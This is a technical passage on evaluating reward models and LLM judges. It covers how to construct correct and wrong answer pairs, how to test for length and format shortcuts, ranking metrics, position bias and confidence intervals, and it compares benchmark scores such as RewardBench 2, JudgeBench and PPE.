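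To compare judges fairly, an evaluator should therefore use pairs from several writers, or at least from a model that is not one of the judges. But if a policy will grade its own answers during training, it should be tested on its own errors, and the lower score is the relevant one.

### Several wrong solutions per question

The maths part of the first RewardBench pairs a correct solution written by a person with a wrong one from GPT-4. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) object that people skip steps when they write out solutions, so the correct and wrong solutions differ in form. The correct solutions consistently have fewer steps, as *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes, so a grader that scores shorter solutions higher will do well. Kim, Kang and colleagues also argue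 that one comparison per question is too few, since a grader may score the correct solution above one wrong solution but not above others.

Their alternative, RewardMATH, has 483 problems. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports that they come from MATH500, the set of 500 problems mentioned above. Each problem has one correct solution and nine wrong ones, and the wrong solutions come from 14 models. The correct solution is a human one that GPT-4 rewrote to spell out the steps, as the wrong ones do. A grader passes a problem only if it scores the correct solution above all nine wrong ones. *AceMath* (2024), a report on a family of maths models, states that accuracy on the RewardBench pairs exceeds 95%, while most reward models reach only about 30% or less on RewardMATH.

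Much of that fall comes from adding more wrong solutions, since guessing succeeds half the time against one but only a tenth of the time against nine. If a grader scores the correct solution above each wrong one with probability a, and the nine comparisons are independent, it passes all nine with probability a⁹. A pass rate of 30% then corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 87%. In practice the comparisons aren't independent, because all nine involve the same correct solution. If correct and wrong solutions have normally distributed scores with the same spread, a 30% pass rate corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 73%.

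The order of the reward models changed between RewardBench and RewardMATH. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b ranks near the top on the RewardBench problems, but on RewardMATH it scored below the model that comes last on RewardBench. Extra wrong solutions of the same kind should lower every score without moving the best models to the bottom. It is more likely that some models had relied on the difference in form between correct and wrong solutions.

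*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* also gives a statistical reason to use several wrong solutions per question. It found that, for a fixed budget, adding responses per question improves a test more than adding questions. Ranking the correct solution against the nine wrong ones also resembles best-of-N, where the correct solution is not selected if even one wrong solution scores higher.

In RewardMATH, GPT-4 wrote all the correct solutions and 14 models wrote the wrong ones, so a grader that favours GPT-4's style may still have an advantage. Sampling the correct and wrong solutions from the same model avoids this, but the errors are less varied.

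### Matching length and format

If the evaluator has sampled 32 answers to a question and 16 are correct, there are 256 possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The evaluator can usually choose pairs whose lengths differ by less than, say, 10% and whose layout is the same. The features to compare include the number of steps, the use of headings and lists, and whether the final answer is in a box. *RIGHTDIFF*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), treats such differences as immaterial unless the question asks for a particular length or format. According to the paper, a judge that learns only from whether its verdict was right can come to rely on these differences and then invent criteria to justify them.

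Strictly matching the lengths of correct and wrong answers can make a test unrealistic if a policy's wrong answers tend to be longer. It is often better to balance length by keeping pairs of unequal length but making the correct answer the longer one in half of them. Length then doesn't predict which answer is correct, and the test still shows whether a grader favors long answers. RM-Bench's restyled answers are an example of such deliberate variation.

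Rewriting answers to match each other is riskier than choosing among unedited ones. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues found that minor changes to the input can push a reward model's accuracy well below chance. If an evaluator rewrites only one answer in a pair, a change in the score may come from the rewriting rather than the error. Evaluators should rewrite both answers in the same way, then recheck both labels.

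Chen and colleagues also selected training pairs by difficulty. Their reward model judged each pair eight times, and they kept the pairs it got right two to six times. This is sensible for training, but a test should not use the same rule on the grader under test, because the rule removes the pairs that the grader always gets wrong. Those pairs contain the errors the grader has most trouble detecting.

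### Testing for shortcuts

A shortcut baseline is a grader designed to ignore correctness. If it does much better than chance on a set of pairs, a reward model could do the same without judging correctness. The simplest baseline uses only length, like the NaiveVerbosityModel that Frick and colleagues include in their comparison. It ranked the correct answer higher in 48% to 52% of pairs on four of PPE's benchmarks, but in only 31% on MBPP-Plus.

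A rule that scores far below 50% is as much a warning sign as one that scores far above it, because the rule can be reversed. Preferring the shorter program would rank up to 69% of the MBPP-Plus pairs correctly, and only one of the 15 reward models and judges in the same comparison did better. Both programs in each pair were sampled from the same model, which removed the differences between writers but not the link between length and correctness.

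When this happens, the evaluator should report accuracy separately for pairs where the length rule is right and pairs where it is wrong. Suppose the rule is right on 69% of pairs and a grader scores 68% overall. The grader might be right on 68% of each group, or on 90% of the first group and 19% of the second. Only the first result would show that the grader is judging by something other than length.

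A small set of pairs can't rule out that surface features predict which solution is correct. The measured accuracy of a rule that uses only those features has a standard error of 2.5 points on 400 pairs and about 8 points on JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs, so even 60% accuracy on the coding pairs is compatible with chance. If the rule combines several features, such as length, headings and number of steps, the evaluator should fit it on the development set and measure its accuracy on other questions.

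A stronger baseline scores the answers without the question. Xu and colleagues tested this by using a public reward model with 1.5 billion parameters to pick the best of 16 solutions from a Qwen maths model. Averaged over four maths benchmarks, the chosen solutions were correct 66.5% of the time when the reward model had the question and 66.1% when it didn't, compared with 64.4% without selection. Removing the question also changed the order of the scores less than removing the first half of each solution did.

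Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess coherence and make little use of the question. The result is also partly what one would expect of a good grader, because many solutions restate the problem and many errors are visible in the solution itself. For example, a grader can see that 2x is not the square of x without seeing the original equation. A high score on the answers alone therefore doesn't mean that a test is broken, but it does mean that the test can't be used to check whether a grader reads the question.

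To test whether a reward model uses the question, the evaluator needs pairs of solutions that can't be ranked without it. For example, one solution might read "Squaring gives x² = x + 6, whose roots are 3 and −2. Only 3 satisfies the original equation." Another might be identical but end "Only −2 satisfies the original equation." The first is correct for √(x + 6) = x and the second for √(x + 6) = −x. If the test includes both questions with the same two solutions, a reward model that ignores the question will score exactly 50%.

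### Renewing the pairs

A set of hard pairs gets easier as graders improve. In the original JudgeBench tests, GPT-4o ranked 57% of the GPT-4o pairs correctly. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists seven recent judges with scores from about 71% to 94%. Near the top of that range, wrong labels may account for many of the remaining disagreements, so small differences between judges mean little. The older sets are still in regular use. For example, *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a new type of reward model on PPE, JudgeBench and RM-Bench, among others.

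Even when an old test set is still hard for graders, its errors come from old models. PPE's wrong answers test whether a grader can catch the mistakes of Claude 3 Haiku or Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A stronger policy makes fewer arithmetic mistakes, and its remaining errors may be unstated assumptions or skipped cases. Training can also shift a policy's errors towards those the grader misses.

Pairs are easy to renew where a checker exists. The evaluator samples new answers from the current policy, checks them and draws new pairs with the same rules. The questions need renewing too, because a fixed list supplies fewer pairs as the policy improves. If a policy's success rate on a question rises from 50% to 95%, the question's chance of passing PPE's filter falls from near certainty to about 7%. LiveBench, one of JudgeBench's sources, publishes new questions every month, which also reduces the risk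 that graders have trained on them. Keeping one older set of pairs unchanged helps show whether a grader's score fell on new pairs because the grader got worse or because the pairs got harder.

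## Scoring a grader's rankings

A grader can get 89%, 67% or 63% for the same scores, depending on which comparisons the evaluator counts. All three figures come from the invented scores below, for three questions with four answers each.

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.4, 1.8, 0.9 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.2, 3.9, 3.1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.8, −1.6, −2.0 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer scores above a randomly drawn wrong one.

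| Metric | What it counts | Value here | Use it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Labelled pairs in which the correct answer scores higher | 8 of 9 (89%) | Choosing between two answers |
| One-correct-in-four accuracy | Questions on which the correct answer scores above all three wrong ones | 2 of 3 (67%) | Best-of-4 |
| AUROC within a question | Correct answers against wrong answers to the same question, averaged over questions | 0.89 | Scoring a group of answers in GRPO |
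| Pooled AUROC | Every correct answer against every wrong answer, whatever the question | 17 of 27 (0.63) | Applying one cut-off score to all questions |

On question 1, the grader ranks two of the three pairs correctly, but best-of-4 would return the wrong answer that scored 2.4. The grader therefore scores two thirds on this question under pairwise accuracy and zero under one-correct-in-four accuracy.

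Pairwise accuracy and AUROC within a question agree here because every question supplies three pairs. With 32 answers per question, a question with 16 correct answers has 256 pairs and one with 4 correct answers has 112, so the first would count more than twice as much if accuracy were computed over all pairs together. Averaging the AUROC over questions gives them equal weight. The spread over questions is also worth reporting. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compared a reward model's scores with a verifier's labels in groups that contained both correct and wrong answers. It reports a mean AUROC of 0.79 and a median of 0.92, so a minority of groups with poor rankings pulls the mean down.

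### Pooling answers from different questions

The pooled figure is lower because the grader gives high scores to answers to question 2 and low scores to answers to question 3, whether they are right or wrong. Subtracting 3 from every score on question 2 and adding 2.5 to every score on question 3 would raise the pooled AUROC from 0.63 to 0.89 without changing the order of the answers to any question. As *Poolwise* (2026) points out, such shifts can alter any decision that pools answers from different questions. Suppose a developer keeps the four highest-scoring of the 12 answers as training data. With the original scores, all four come from question 2 and only one is correct, whereas three are correct with the shifted scores.

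Pooling answers across questions can also make a predictor look better than it is. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) considers a predictor whose score depends only on the question, and notes that its AUROC within a question is exactly 0.5 because all answers to that question tie. Its pooled AUROC can still be high if it gives higher scores to answers to easy questions, which are more often correct.

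When answers to many questions are pooled, most pairs compare answers to different questions. If there are 100 questions, all with the same number of correct answers and the same number of wrong ones, only 1% of the pairs of correct and wrong answers share a question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measured the effect of pooling on scores for how certain a language model is of its own answers. For one such score, AUROC was 0.583 on pairs from the same question, 0.801 on pairs from different questions and 0.799 pooled. Someone who saw only the pooled figure would greatly overestimate how well the score could select among answers to one question.

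Frick and colleagues rescale the scores before pooling them, so that each question's lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. On the invented scores, this gives a pooled AUROC of 0.91. The rescaling suits a grader that will only compare answers to the same question, but it hides differences in score level between questions, which matter when one cut-off applies to all of them. It also gives the highest-scoring answer to every question a 1, even if that answer is wrong. An evaluator who plans to use a cut-off should pool the original scores and measure the false-positive and false-negative rates at that cut-off. Evaluators use the Brier score or calibration error to check whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being correct, which none of these ranking metrics measures.

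### The best-of-K curve

One-correct-in-four accuracy measures selection only from sets of four answers. A best-of-K curve shows how often the selected answer is correct as the number of candidates, K, grows. For each K, the evaluator draws random sets of K answers to a question, takes the answer the grader scores highest in each set and records whether it is correct. The upper limit is the share of sets that contain at least one correct answer, because perfect selection would find a correct answer in each of them.

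| K | Perfect selection | Invented grader | Gap in points | Question 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 44% | 6 | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 58% | 17 | 25% |
| 4 | 100% | 67% | 33 | 0% |

The average rises with K, but the gap widens. On question 1, the curve rises and then falls to zero because larger sets are more likely to include the overrated wrong answer.

The evaluator can compute the curve exactly from a fixed pool of N scored answers. With the answers sorted from lowest to highest and no equal scores, the answer in position i is the highest in a random set of K with probability

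C(i − 1, K − 1) / C(N, K),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding these probabilities for the correct answers gives the curve's height at K. The correct answer to question 1 is third of four, so at K = 2 its probability is C(2, 1) / C(4, 2) = 2/6, or 33%.

Frick and colleagues summarise the curve up to K = 32 with its maximum, its final value and its average squared error relative to the best available answer. When correctness is either 0 or 1, the squared error equals the plain gap, so the third number is the average of the gap column, 14 points here. A final value below the maximum means extra candidates have begun to make the results worse. The curve is noisiest at its right-hand end, because a pool of 32 answers contains only one set of 32.

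### From pairs to a four-way choice

If a grader ranks 90% of pairs correctly and its errors are independent, it scores the correct answer above three wrong ones with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. The errors usually aren't independent, as with RewardMATH, because a correct solution that the grader underrates will probably score below several wrong ones. The wrong answers may also share a mistake that the grader misses.

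If each question has one correct solution and three wrong ones, a grader with 90% pairwise accuracy ranks the correct solution first on 70% to 90% of questions. The figure is 70% if each failed question has just one misranked pair, and 90% if each has all three pairs misranked. It is about 78% if the scores of correct and wrong solutions follow normal distributions with the same spread.

A grader's pairwise accuracy doesn't determine how well it picks the best answer. In *You Only Judge Once* (2026), R1-Reward beats MM-RLHF-Reward on a test with video questions by 1.4 points on pairs (68.4% to 67.0%) but by 8.2 points at picking the best answer (44.8% to 36.6%). *RMGAP* (2026), a test of how reward models handle different preferences, therefore reports both pairwise and best-of-4 accuracy.

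Two papers can also use the same test set and mean different things by accuracy. For all domains except Ties, RewardBench 2 officially measures how often the grader picks the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) splits each question into three pairs and reports the share of pairs the grader ranks correctly, so random guessing scores 50%. Scores computed this way are not comparable with the official ones.

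When a judge sees only two answers at a time, how often it picks the correct one from a larger set also depends on how the comparisons are arranged. To choose among N answers, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) shuffles them, compares the first two and then compares each winner with the next answer, using N − 1 comparisons in all. A correct answer that comes last has to win only once. With four answers and an independent 90% chance of winning each comparison, the correct one is chosen 79% of the time, compared with 73% if it always had to beat all three others. An evaluator should therefore use the selection procedure planned for deployment.

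### Equal scores and several correct answers

If a grader gives every answer the same score, its accuracy depends on how ties are counted. It gets 0% if the correct answer must score strictly higher, 100% if ties count as correct, and 50%, the same as guessing, if each tied pair earns half credit. Half credit is the usual convention in AUROC.

When a grader rates four answers and the correct one ties for the top rating, Malik and colleagues give it 0.5 for a two-way tie, 0.33 for a three-way tie and 0.25 for a four-way tie. These scores equal the chance of picking the correct answer if the grader breaks ties at random. Evaluators should check that their code follows the same rule, since many functions return the first maximum in a list. If the correct answer always comes first in the file, such a function counts every one of these ties as a success.

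Exact ties come mainly from judges that rate answers from 1 to 10. Across published item-level results for 188 graders on the test by Malik and colleagues, about 2% of scores are fractional. The share can be much higher for a particular judge, so it is worth reporting separately for each one.

When a question has several correct answers, a grader has no reason to separate them widely. The Ties score in RewardBench 2 therefore tests the size of the gaps as well as the ranking. Let c_min and c_max be the lowest and highest scores among the correct answers, and w_max the highest among the wrong ones. If the margin between correct and wrong runs from the lowest correct score to the highest wrong one, the conditions are

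c_min > w_max, and c_min − w_max > c_max − c_min.

Suppose the task is to name a colour of the rainbow. One grader gives "red" 3.0, "blue" 2.8, "green" 2.5 and the wrong answer "brown" 1.2. It meets both conditions because it ranks every correct answer above the wrong one, and its margin of 1.3 exceeds the spread of 0.5 among the correct answers. A second grader gives the same answers 5.0, 3.0, 1.5 and 1.2. It also ranks them correctly, but its margin of 0.3 is smaller than its spread of 3.5.

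The difference affects training. If these four answers formed a GRPO group, subtracting the mean would give "green" an advantage of +0.13 under the first grader and −1.18 under the second. Training with the second grader would make "green" less probable even though it is correct, and would discourage it almost as strongly as "brown" (−1.48). Malik and colleagues included the margin test because they wanted the push towards correctness to exceed the push towards fewer kinds of correct answer.

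### Testing judges

A judge that compares two answers may favour the one it reads first or second. The remedy is to run every pair twice, swapping the answers the second time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did this for 1,120 pairs. Llama3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs, Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 44.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25.3%.

Repeating the same prompt does not reveal position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) observes that a judge that always picks the first answer would give the same verdict every time while making the largest possible position error.

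Researchers count inconsistent verdicts in different ways. Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs, each in both orders, and is right both times on 130, wrong both times on 20, and inconsistent on 50.

| Treatment of inconsistent pairs | Score | Random verdicts would score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 65% | 25% |
| Count as ties, with half credit | 77.5% | 50% |
| Leave out | 86.7% | 50% |

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) counts pairs with inconsistent verdicts as wrong, while *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts them as ties. Counting them as wrong suits a user who will act only on consistent verdicts. Counting them as ties, worth half credit each, gives the score expected if ties were broken at random. Leaving them out inflates the score because it tends to remove the hardest pairs. Publishing the numbers of correct, wrong and inconsistent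 pairs lets readers apply whichever rule they need.

Judges may also give no usable verdict, or fail because the prompt exceeds their input limit. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) counts these failures as incorrect. This is a sensible default, because excluding them would favour judges that fail on long or difficult answers. When *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) tested two reasoning models with three kinds of prompt on two sets of maths solutions, between 3.2% and 18.6% of the judgements were invalid. On one set, OlympiadBench, each model scored best with the prompt that also gave it the most invalid judgements. The evaluator should set the retry rules before the test, allow every judge the same number of retries, and report the failure rate.

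Accuracy comparisons also leave out compute, which can differ greatly between graders. A scalar reward model scores 32 answers in 32 runs. A judge needs 31 comparisons for the successive procedure above, or 62 if it sees each pair in both orders. Comparing every possible pair in both orders takes 992. Any reasoning the judge writes adds to the compute. Larger models also take longer to run. Malik and colleagues report that one run of their test takes about 8 minutes for a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters and 30 minutes for one with 70 billion.

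An evaluator can give each grader the same amount of processor time and use it in whatever way works best for that grader. At those speeds, the smaller model could score 60 answers in the time the larger one takes to score 16. If the smaller model selects better from 60 answers than the larger one does from 16, it may be the better choice despite its lower pairwise accuracy. The time limit should include generating the extra answers. Similarly, if one judge takes a majority vote over eight verdicts, a single-verdict judge should be allowed the same amount of computation.

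### Uncertainty

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the highest average in Malik and colleagues' results, scores 77.6% on the maths domain of RewardBench 2. That is 142 of 183 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. For a score p on n independent questions, the standard error and the 95% interval are then

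SE = √(p(1 − p) / n), and p ± 1.96 × SE.

With p = 0.776 and n = 183, the standard error is 3.1 points and the interval is about ±6 points, from 71.6% to 83.6%. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of the same reward model scores 77.0%, which is one question fewer, so their order on maths is very weak evidence of which is better. The interval covers only luck in the choice of questions, not wrong labels or differences between these questions and those in deployment.

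The formula works badly for small sets and scores close to 100%. If a judge gets 30 of JudgeBench's 31 Claude coding pairs right, the formula gives an interval of 90.5% to 103%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. The Wilson interval here is 84% to 99%.

**Comparing two graders.** When two graders answer the same questions, the evaluator should analyse the differences question by question. Suppose grader A gets 142 of 183 questions right and grader B gets 130, a lead of 6.6 points. Treating the scores as separate samples gives an interval of ±8.9 points for the difference, which includes zero. Now suppose that only A is right on 16 questions and only B on 4. The other 163 questions don't favour either grader. Writing b and c for the two counts, the standard error of the difference is

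√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = 2.4 points,

so the interval shrinks to ±4.7 points, from 1.9 to 11.3. McNemar's test, which *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses to compare ways of prompting a judge, also relies only on these 20 disagreements. Its statistic with a continuity correction is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 6.05, above the 5% threshold of 3.84. A paired comparison requires each grader's result on each question, which is a good reason to publish more than averages. If the graders disagree on 11% of questions, as here, an interval of ±3 points takes about 470 questions.

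PPE's roughly 12,800 pairs come from only 2,555 questions, so they carry less information than the same number of independent pairs. At an accuracy of 64%, treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. If the five pairs from each question always succeeded or failed together, it would be 0.95 points. The actual standard error lies between these two figures. In tests with several items per passage or question, Miller found that correcting for this grouping made standard errors up to three times as large.

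The evaluator can allow for this by resampling whole questions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases of the same question:

1. Draw questions at random with replacement until the sample has as many questions as the original set.
2. Include every answer and pair that belongs to each drawn question, and repeat them if the question comes up twice.
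3. Calculate the metric on this sample.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the interval.

Miller gives a formula for a simple average and considers resampling unnecessary there, but resampling is convenient for AUROC and best-of-K curves. For a paired comparison, both graders' results on a question must be drawn together. If several policies answered the same question, as in PPE, all their answers belong to one group.

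### Weak domains and difficult questions

An average can hide a domain in which a grader does worse than guessing. InternLM2-7B has a mean accuracy of 60% over PPE's five benchmarks and reaches 73% on maths, its best domain, but it scores 44% on the programming problems of MBPP-Plus. That low score is consistent with Gui and colleagues' experiments, in which the model's best-of-32 selections were harmful, though the link between length and correctness in the MBPP-Plus pairs may partly explain the score.

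The same problem affects the highest scores on RewardBench 2.

| Grader | Average | Maths | Precise instructions | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 79.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 80.5 |

The maths column, where the judge leads by 12 points, is a better starting point than the average for someone training a policy on maths. The average also depends on how the domains are weighted. The Hugging Face leaderboard weights all six equally, so each of the 160 instruction-following questions counts about three times as much as each of the 495 focus questions.

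Reporting a grader's worst-domain score alongside its average reveals weaknesses that the average can hide. Frick and colleagues argue that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain during training. But the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low. If a grader's true accuracy is 80% in each of five domains and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, its lowest score will average about 76.5%. The worst-domain score therefore needs its own confidence interval, and preferably a second measurement on new questions.

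Difficulty can matter as much as subject. *Process Reward Models That Think* sorted physics questions into four levels by how often one language model solved them in 32 attempts. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 graders that accept or reject single answers. It found that as problems got harder, the graders recognised fewer correct answers, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no consistent trend. Reporting only overall accuracy would hide this difference.

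Scores by difficulty also let the evaluator adjust for a different mix of questions. Suppose a grader ranks 95% of pairs correctly on easy questions and 70% on hard ones. It would score 90% on a test with 80% easy questions, but only 75% on a training set with 80% hard questions. The policy's own success rate is a good measure of difficulty here, and the evaluator should update it as the policy improves.

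## How often graders rank correctly when answers can be checked

In 2024, the best graders ranked most maths pairs correctly but did only a little better than guessing on graduate-level science. In the PPE results of Frick and colleagues, Claude 3.5 was the best judge on three of the five benchmarks. It ranked 86% of MATH pairs, 81% of MMLU-Pro pairs and 63% of GPQA pairs correctly. On the short programs of MBPP-Plus it scored 54%, while the best grader, a reward model with eight billion parameters, scored 74%. The reward models InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward both fell below chance on these programs, with Nemotron scoring 49% despite its 340 billion parameters.

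RewardBench 2, as published at ICLR 2026, shows similar unevenness, with a different kind of grader leading in each of three domains. The table gives each kind of grader's highest score among the leading models that Malik and colleagues list. Guessing scores 25%.

| Kind of grader | Factuality | Maths | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| LMUnit, a pair of judges trained for evaluation | 87.2 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
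| General language models used as judges | 82.7 | 89.8 | 61.9 |

General language models lead by 12 points on maths and trail in the other two domains. Their row takes its factuality score from Claude Opus 4 and its other two scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached only 75.5% on factuality. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts on each judge and reported the better result, which favours the judges slightly.

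Model size explains only part of the differences in score. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The larger one scored 8 points higher on maths (69.9% against 61.7%) and 7 points higher on factuality, but 2.5 points lower on precise instructions. The last difference is four questions, so it could easily be luck.

### Scores from late 2026

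The newest results include tests of decision models, which are judges that return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared 14 decision models with judges built on general language models. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) tested ReVeR, a small judge that can run Python code. The table combines some results from both papers with two rows from Wang and colleagues, who took many of their comparison scores from the developers of the Skywork reward models. "Hosted" marks models tested through an online service.

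| Grader | Size | Tested by | Judgements | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | PPE correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | Hosted | Subramanian, Nov 2026 | 2 per pair | 88.5 | 94.7 | 94.6 (best of 16) |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | Hosted | Subramanian, Nov 2026 | 2 per pair | 87.8 | 93.1 | 91.2 (best of 16) |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | Hosted | Subramanian, Nov 2026 | 2 per pair | 82.7 | 84.4 | 74.4 (best of 16) |
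| DReX-Max, a decision model | Hosted | Subramanian, Nov 2026 | 2 per pair | 87.0 | 83.7 | 79.3 (best of 16, with a checklist) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with reasoning | 4 billion | Subramanian, Nov 2026 | 1 per pair | 85.0 | 84.0 | |
| ReVeR | 4 billion | Liu and Wang, Oct 2026 | 1 per answer | 55.0 (precise instructions only) | 64.4 (knowledge), 72.9 (reasoning) | |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | Its developers, 2025, quoted by Wang and colleagues, Sep 2026 | 1 per answer | 78.2 | 73.4 | 75.1 (pairs) |
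| DRM-Multi-8B | 8 billion | Wang and colleagues, Sep 2026 | 32 per answer | 65.6 | 58.6 | 63.8 (pairs) |

Scores are safest to compare between rows with the same tester. Subramanian used a sample of 300 RewardBench 2 questions. The full set in that study has 1,763 questions, the same number as the benchmark has outside its Ties domain, but the official average counts Ties as one of six domains. Claude Opus 5.5's 88.5% therefore can't be compared with 84.1%, the best average in the published results. With 300 questions, its 95% interval is about ±3.6 points, so the sample doesn't separate the top three graders. The two kinds of PPE score differ even more. The best-of-16 score is the share of 180 questions on which the judge's top-ranked answer is correct, while the pairwise score is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the correct answer higher.

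Some scores from 2026 don't belong in the table. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 by pairwise comparison, an easier format, and reported 92.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 91.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. At least part of these models' apparent lead comes from the format. The same paper gives an older reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, 79.7%, while Wang and colleagues give it 71.8%. *RM-OPD* (2026) also splits each four-answer question into three comparisons. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports 79% for GPT-4o-mini on RewardBench 2 items, well above the 64.9% that Wang and colleagues list for the larger GPT-4o, which suggests that the two papers used different methods.

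Copying scores can also introduce errors. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives the eight-billion-parameter version of TIR-Judge, another judge that runs code, 60.8% on JudgeBench's knowledge pairs and 71.7% on its reasoning pairs. Liu and Wang list the same scores for the four-billion-parameter version, so one of the papers probably has the size wrong.

A newer model isn't always a better judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) compared seventeen graders, including GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting. Astra tied for best on JudgeBench, but it was 1.1 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol over 4,850 judgements pooled from three public test sets. Sol also cost half as much.

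### Reasoning before the verdict

The clearest evidence that written reasoning helps graders comes from running the same model with and without it. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6's accuracy from 84.4% to 93.1% on JudgeBench, removing more than half of its errors, and from 74.4% to 91.2% on PPE. The gain on RewardBench 2 was only 5 points, probably because that set also includes safety and off-topic answers, which take less reasoning to judge.

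Reasoning can also make up for a large difference in size. It raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on JudgeBench from 65.6% to 84.0%, about level with GPT-5.6 without reasoning. With reasoning, Qwen took a median of 117 seconds per judgement on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B, a decision model of the same size. Subramanian limited Qwen's reasoning to 4,000 tokens, which cut it short for 26% to 63% of verdicts, depending on the test set, so a longer limit might raise its accuracy. The reasoning version saw each pair in only one order.

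Results from 2024 hinted that judges rank math solutions more accurately when they write their own answer first. Frick and colleagues ran three judges with instructions from two chatbot tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Only Arena-Hard's instructions tell the judge to write its own answer before judging. On MATH, Claude 3.5 scored 86% with Arena-Hard's instructions and 63% with AlpacaEval's, and GPT-4o-mini scored 81% and 64%. The instructions differ in other ways too, but Claude's 23-point gap on the same pairs is larger than most gaps between models. On MBPP-Plus, the choice of instructions changed Claude's score by only 2 points.

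Training a model to reason before its verdict helps less reliably. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two eight-billion-parameter models on 5,000 preference pairs, rewarding them for reaching the labelled verdict after a written argument. Their JudgeBench scores count inconsistent verdicts as wrong, so random verdicts would score 25%. Tulu3-8B-SFT rose from 22.7% to 35.8%, while Qwen3-8B fell from 60.9% to 60.1%. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-8B fell from 69.7% to 67.6%. Tulu3 started near chance, so it had a lot to learn, whereas Qwen3 had probably learned to reason in its earlier training. The preference pairs also came from general chat data, which may have taught Qwen3 little about checking solutions.

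What the judge reasons about also matters. Zhang and colleagues trained copies of one base model to reason in different ways and tested them on the questions with objective answers from five test sets. After supervised and reinforcement learning, the copy that solved the problem before judging averaged 77.7%, only slightly above the 76.4% of the copy with ordinary, unstructured reasoning. The copy that assessed the answers against a long list of criteria averaged only 71.5%, perhaps because considering clarity and tone took up space that it needed to check the result.

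### Reference answers and checklists

A judge that can't solve a problem can still compare answers with someone else's solution. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one short reference answer per problem and asked each decision model whether a response's final answer agreed with it. In another condition, the models answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each response. Some of these questions were general, and Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote others for the specific problem. Four of the 14 models illustrate the results.

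| Decision model | JudgeBench: alone | With checklist | With reference | RewardBench 2: alone | With checklist | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | 83.7 | 80.6 | 91.0 | 87.0 | 84.7 | 81.8 |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3 | 79.1 | 91.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 75.4 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 74.6 | 78.0 | 91.1 | 75.7 | 78.7 | 81.1 |
| Kev-4B | 66.6 | 68.3 | 88.0 | 57.3 | 71.0 | 68.5 |

On JudgeBench, the reference raised the scores of all 14 models by 7 to 21 points, while the checklist changed them by −3 to +4. A checklist helps little when the hard part is finding the right answer. Eleven of the models started between 69% and 85% and reached between 90.3% and 93.4% with the reference. This narrow range suggests that the quality of the reference had become the main limit. If GPT-5.6 gets a question wrong, every judge that relies on its answer is likely to get it wrong too.

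On RewardBench 2, giving the judge a reference answer lowered the scores of the four strongest models by 1 to 8 points. Many of the benchmark's questions have no single final answer. A response can agree with the reference and still break a formatting constraint, and two good explanations can differ. Evaluators who use references should therefore provide them only for questions with one definite answer.

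In the reference condition, the models also judged each response separately instead of choosing between two. But models in the checklist condition did the same without showing the gain, so most of the improvement on JudgeBench probably comes from the reference itself.

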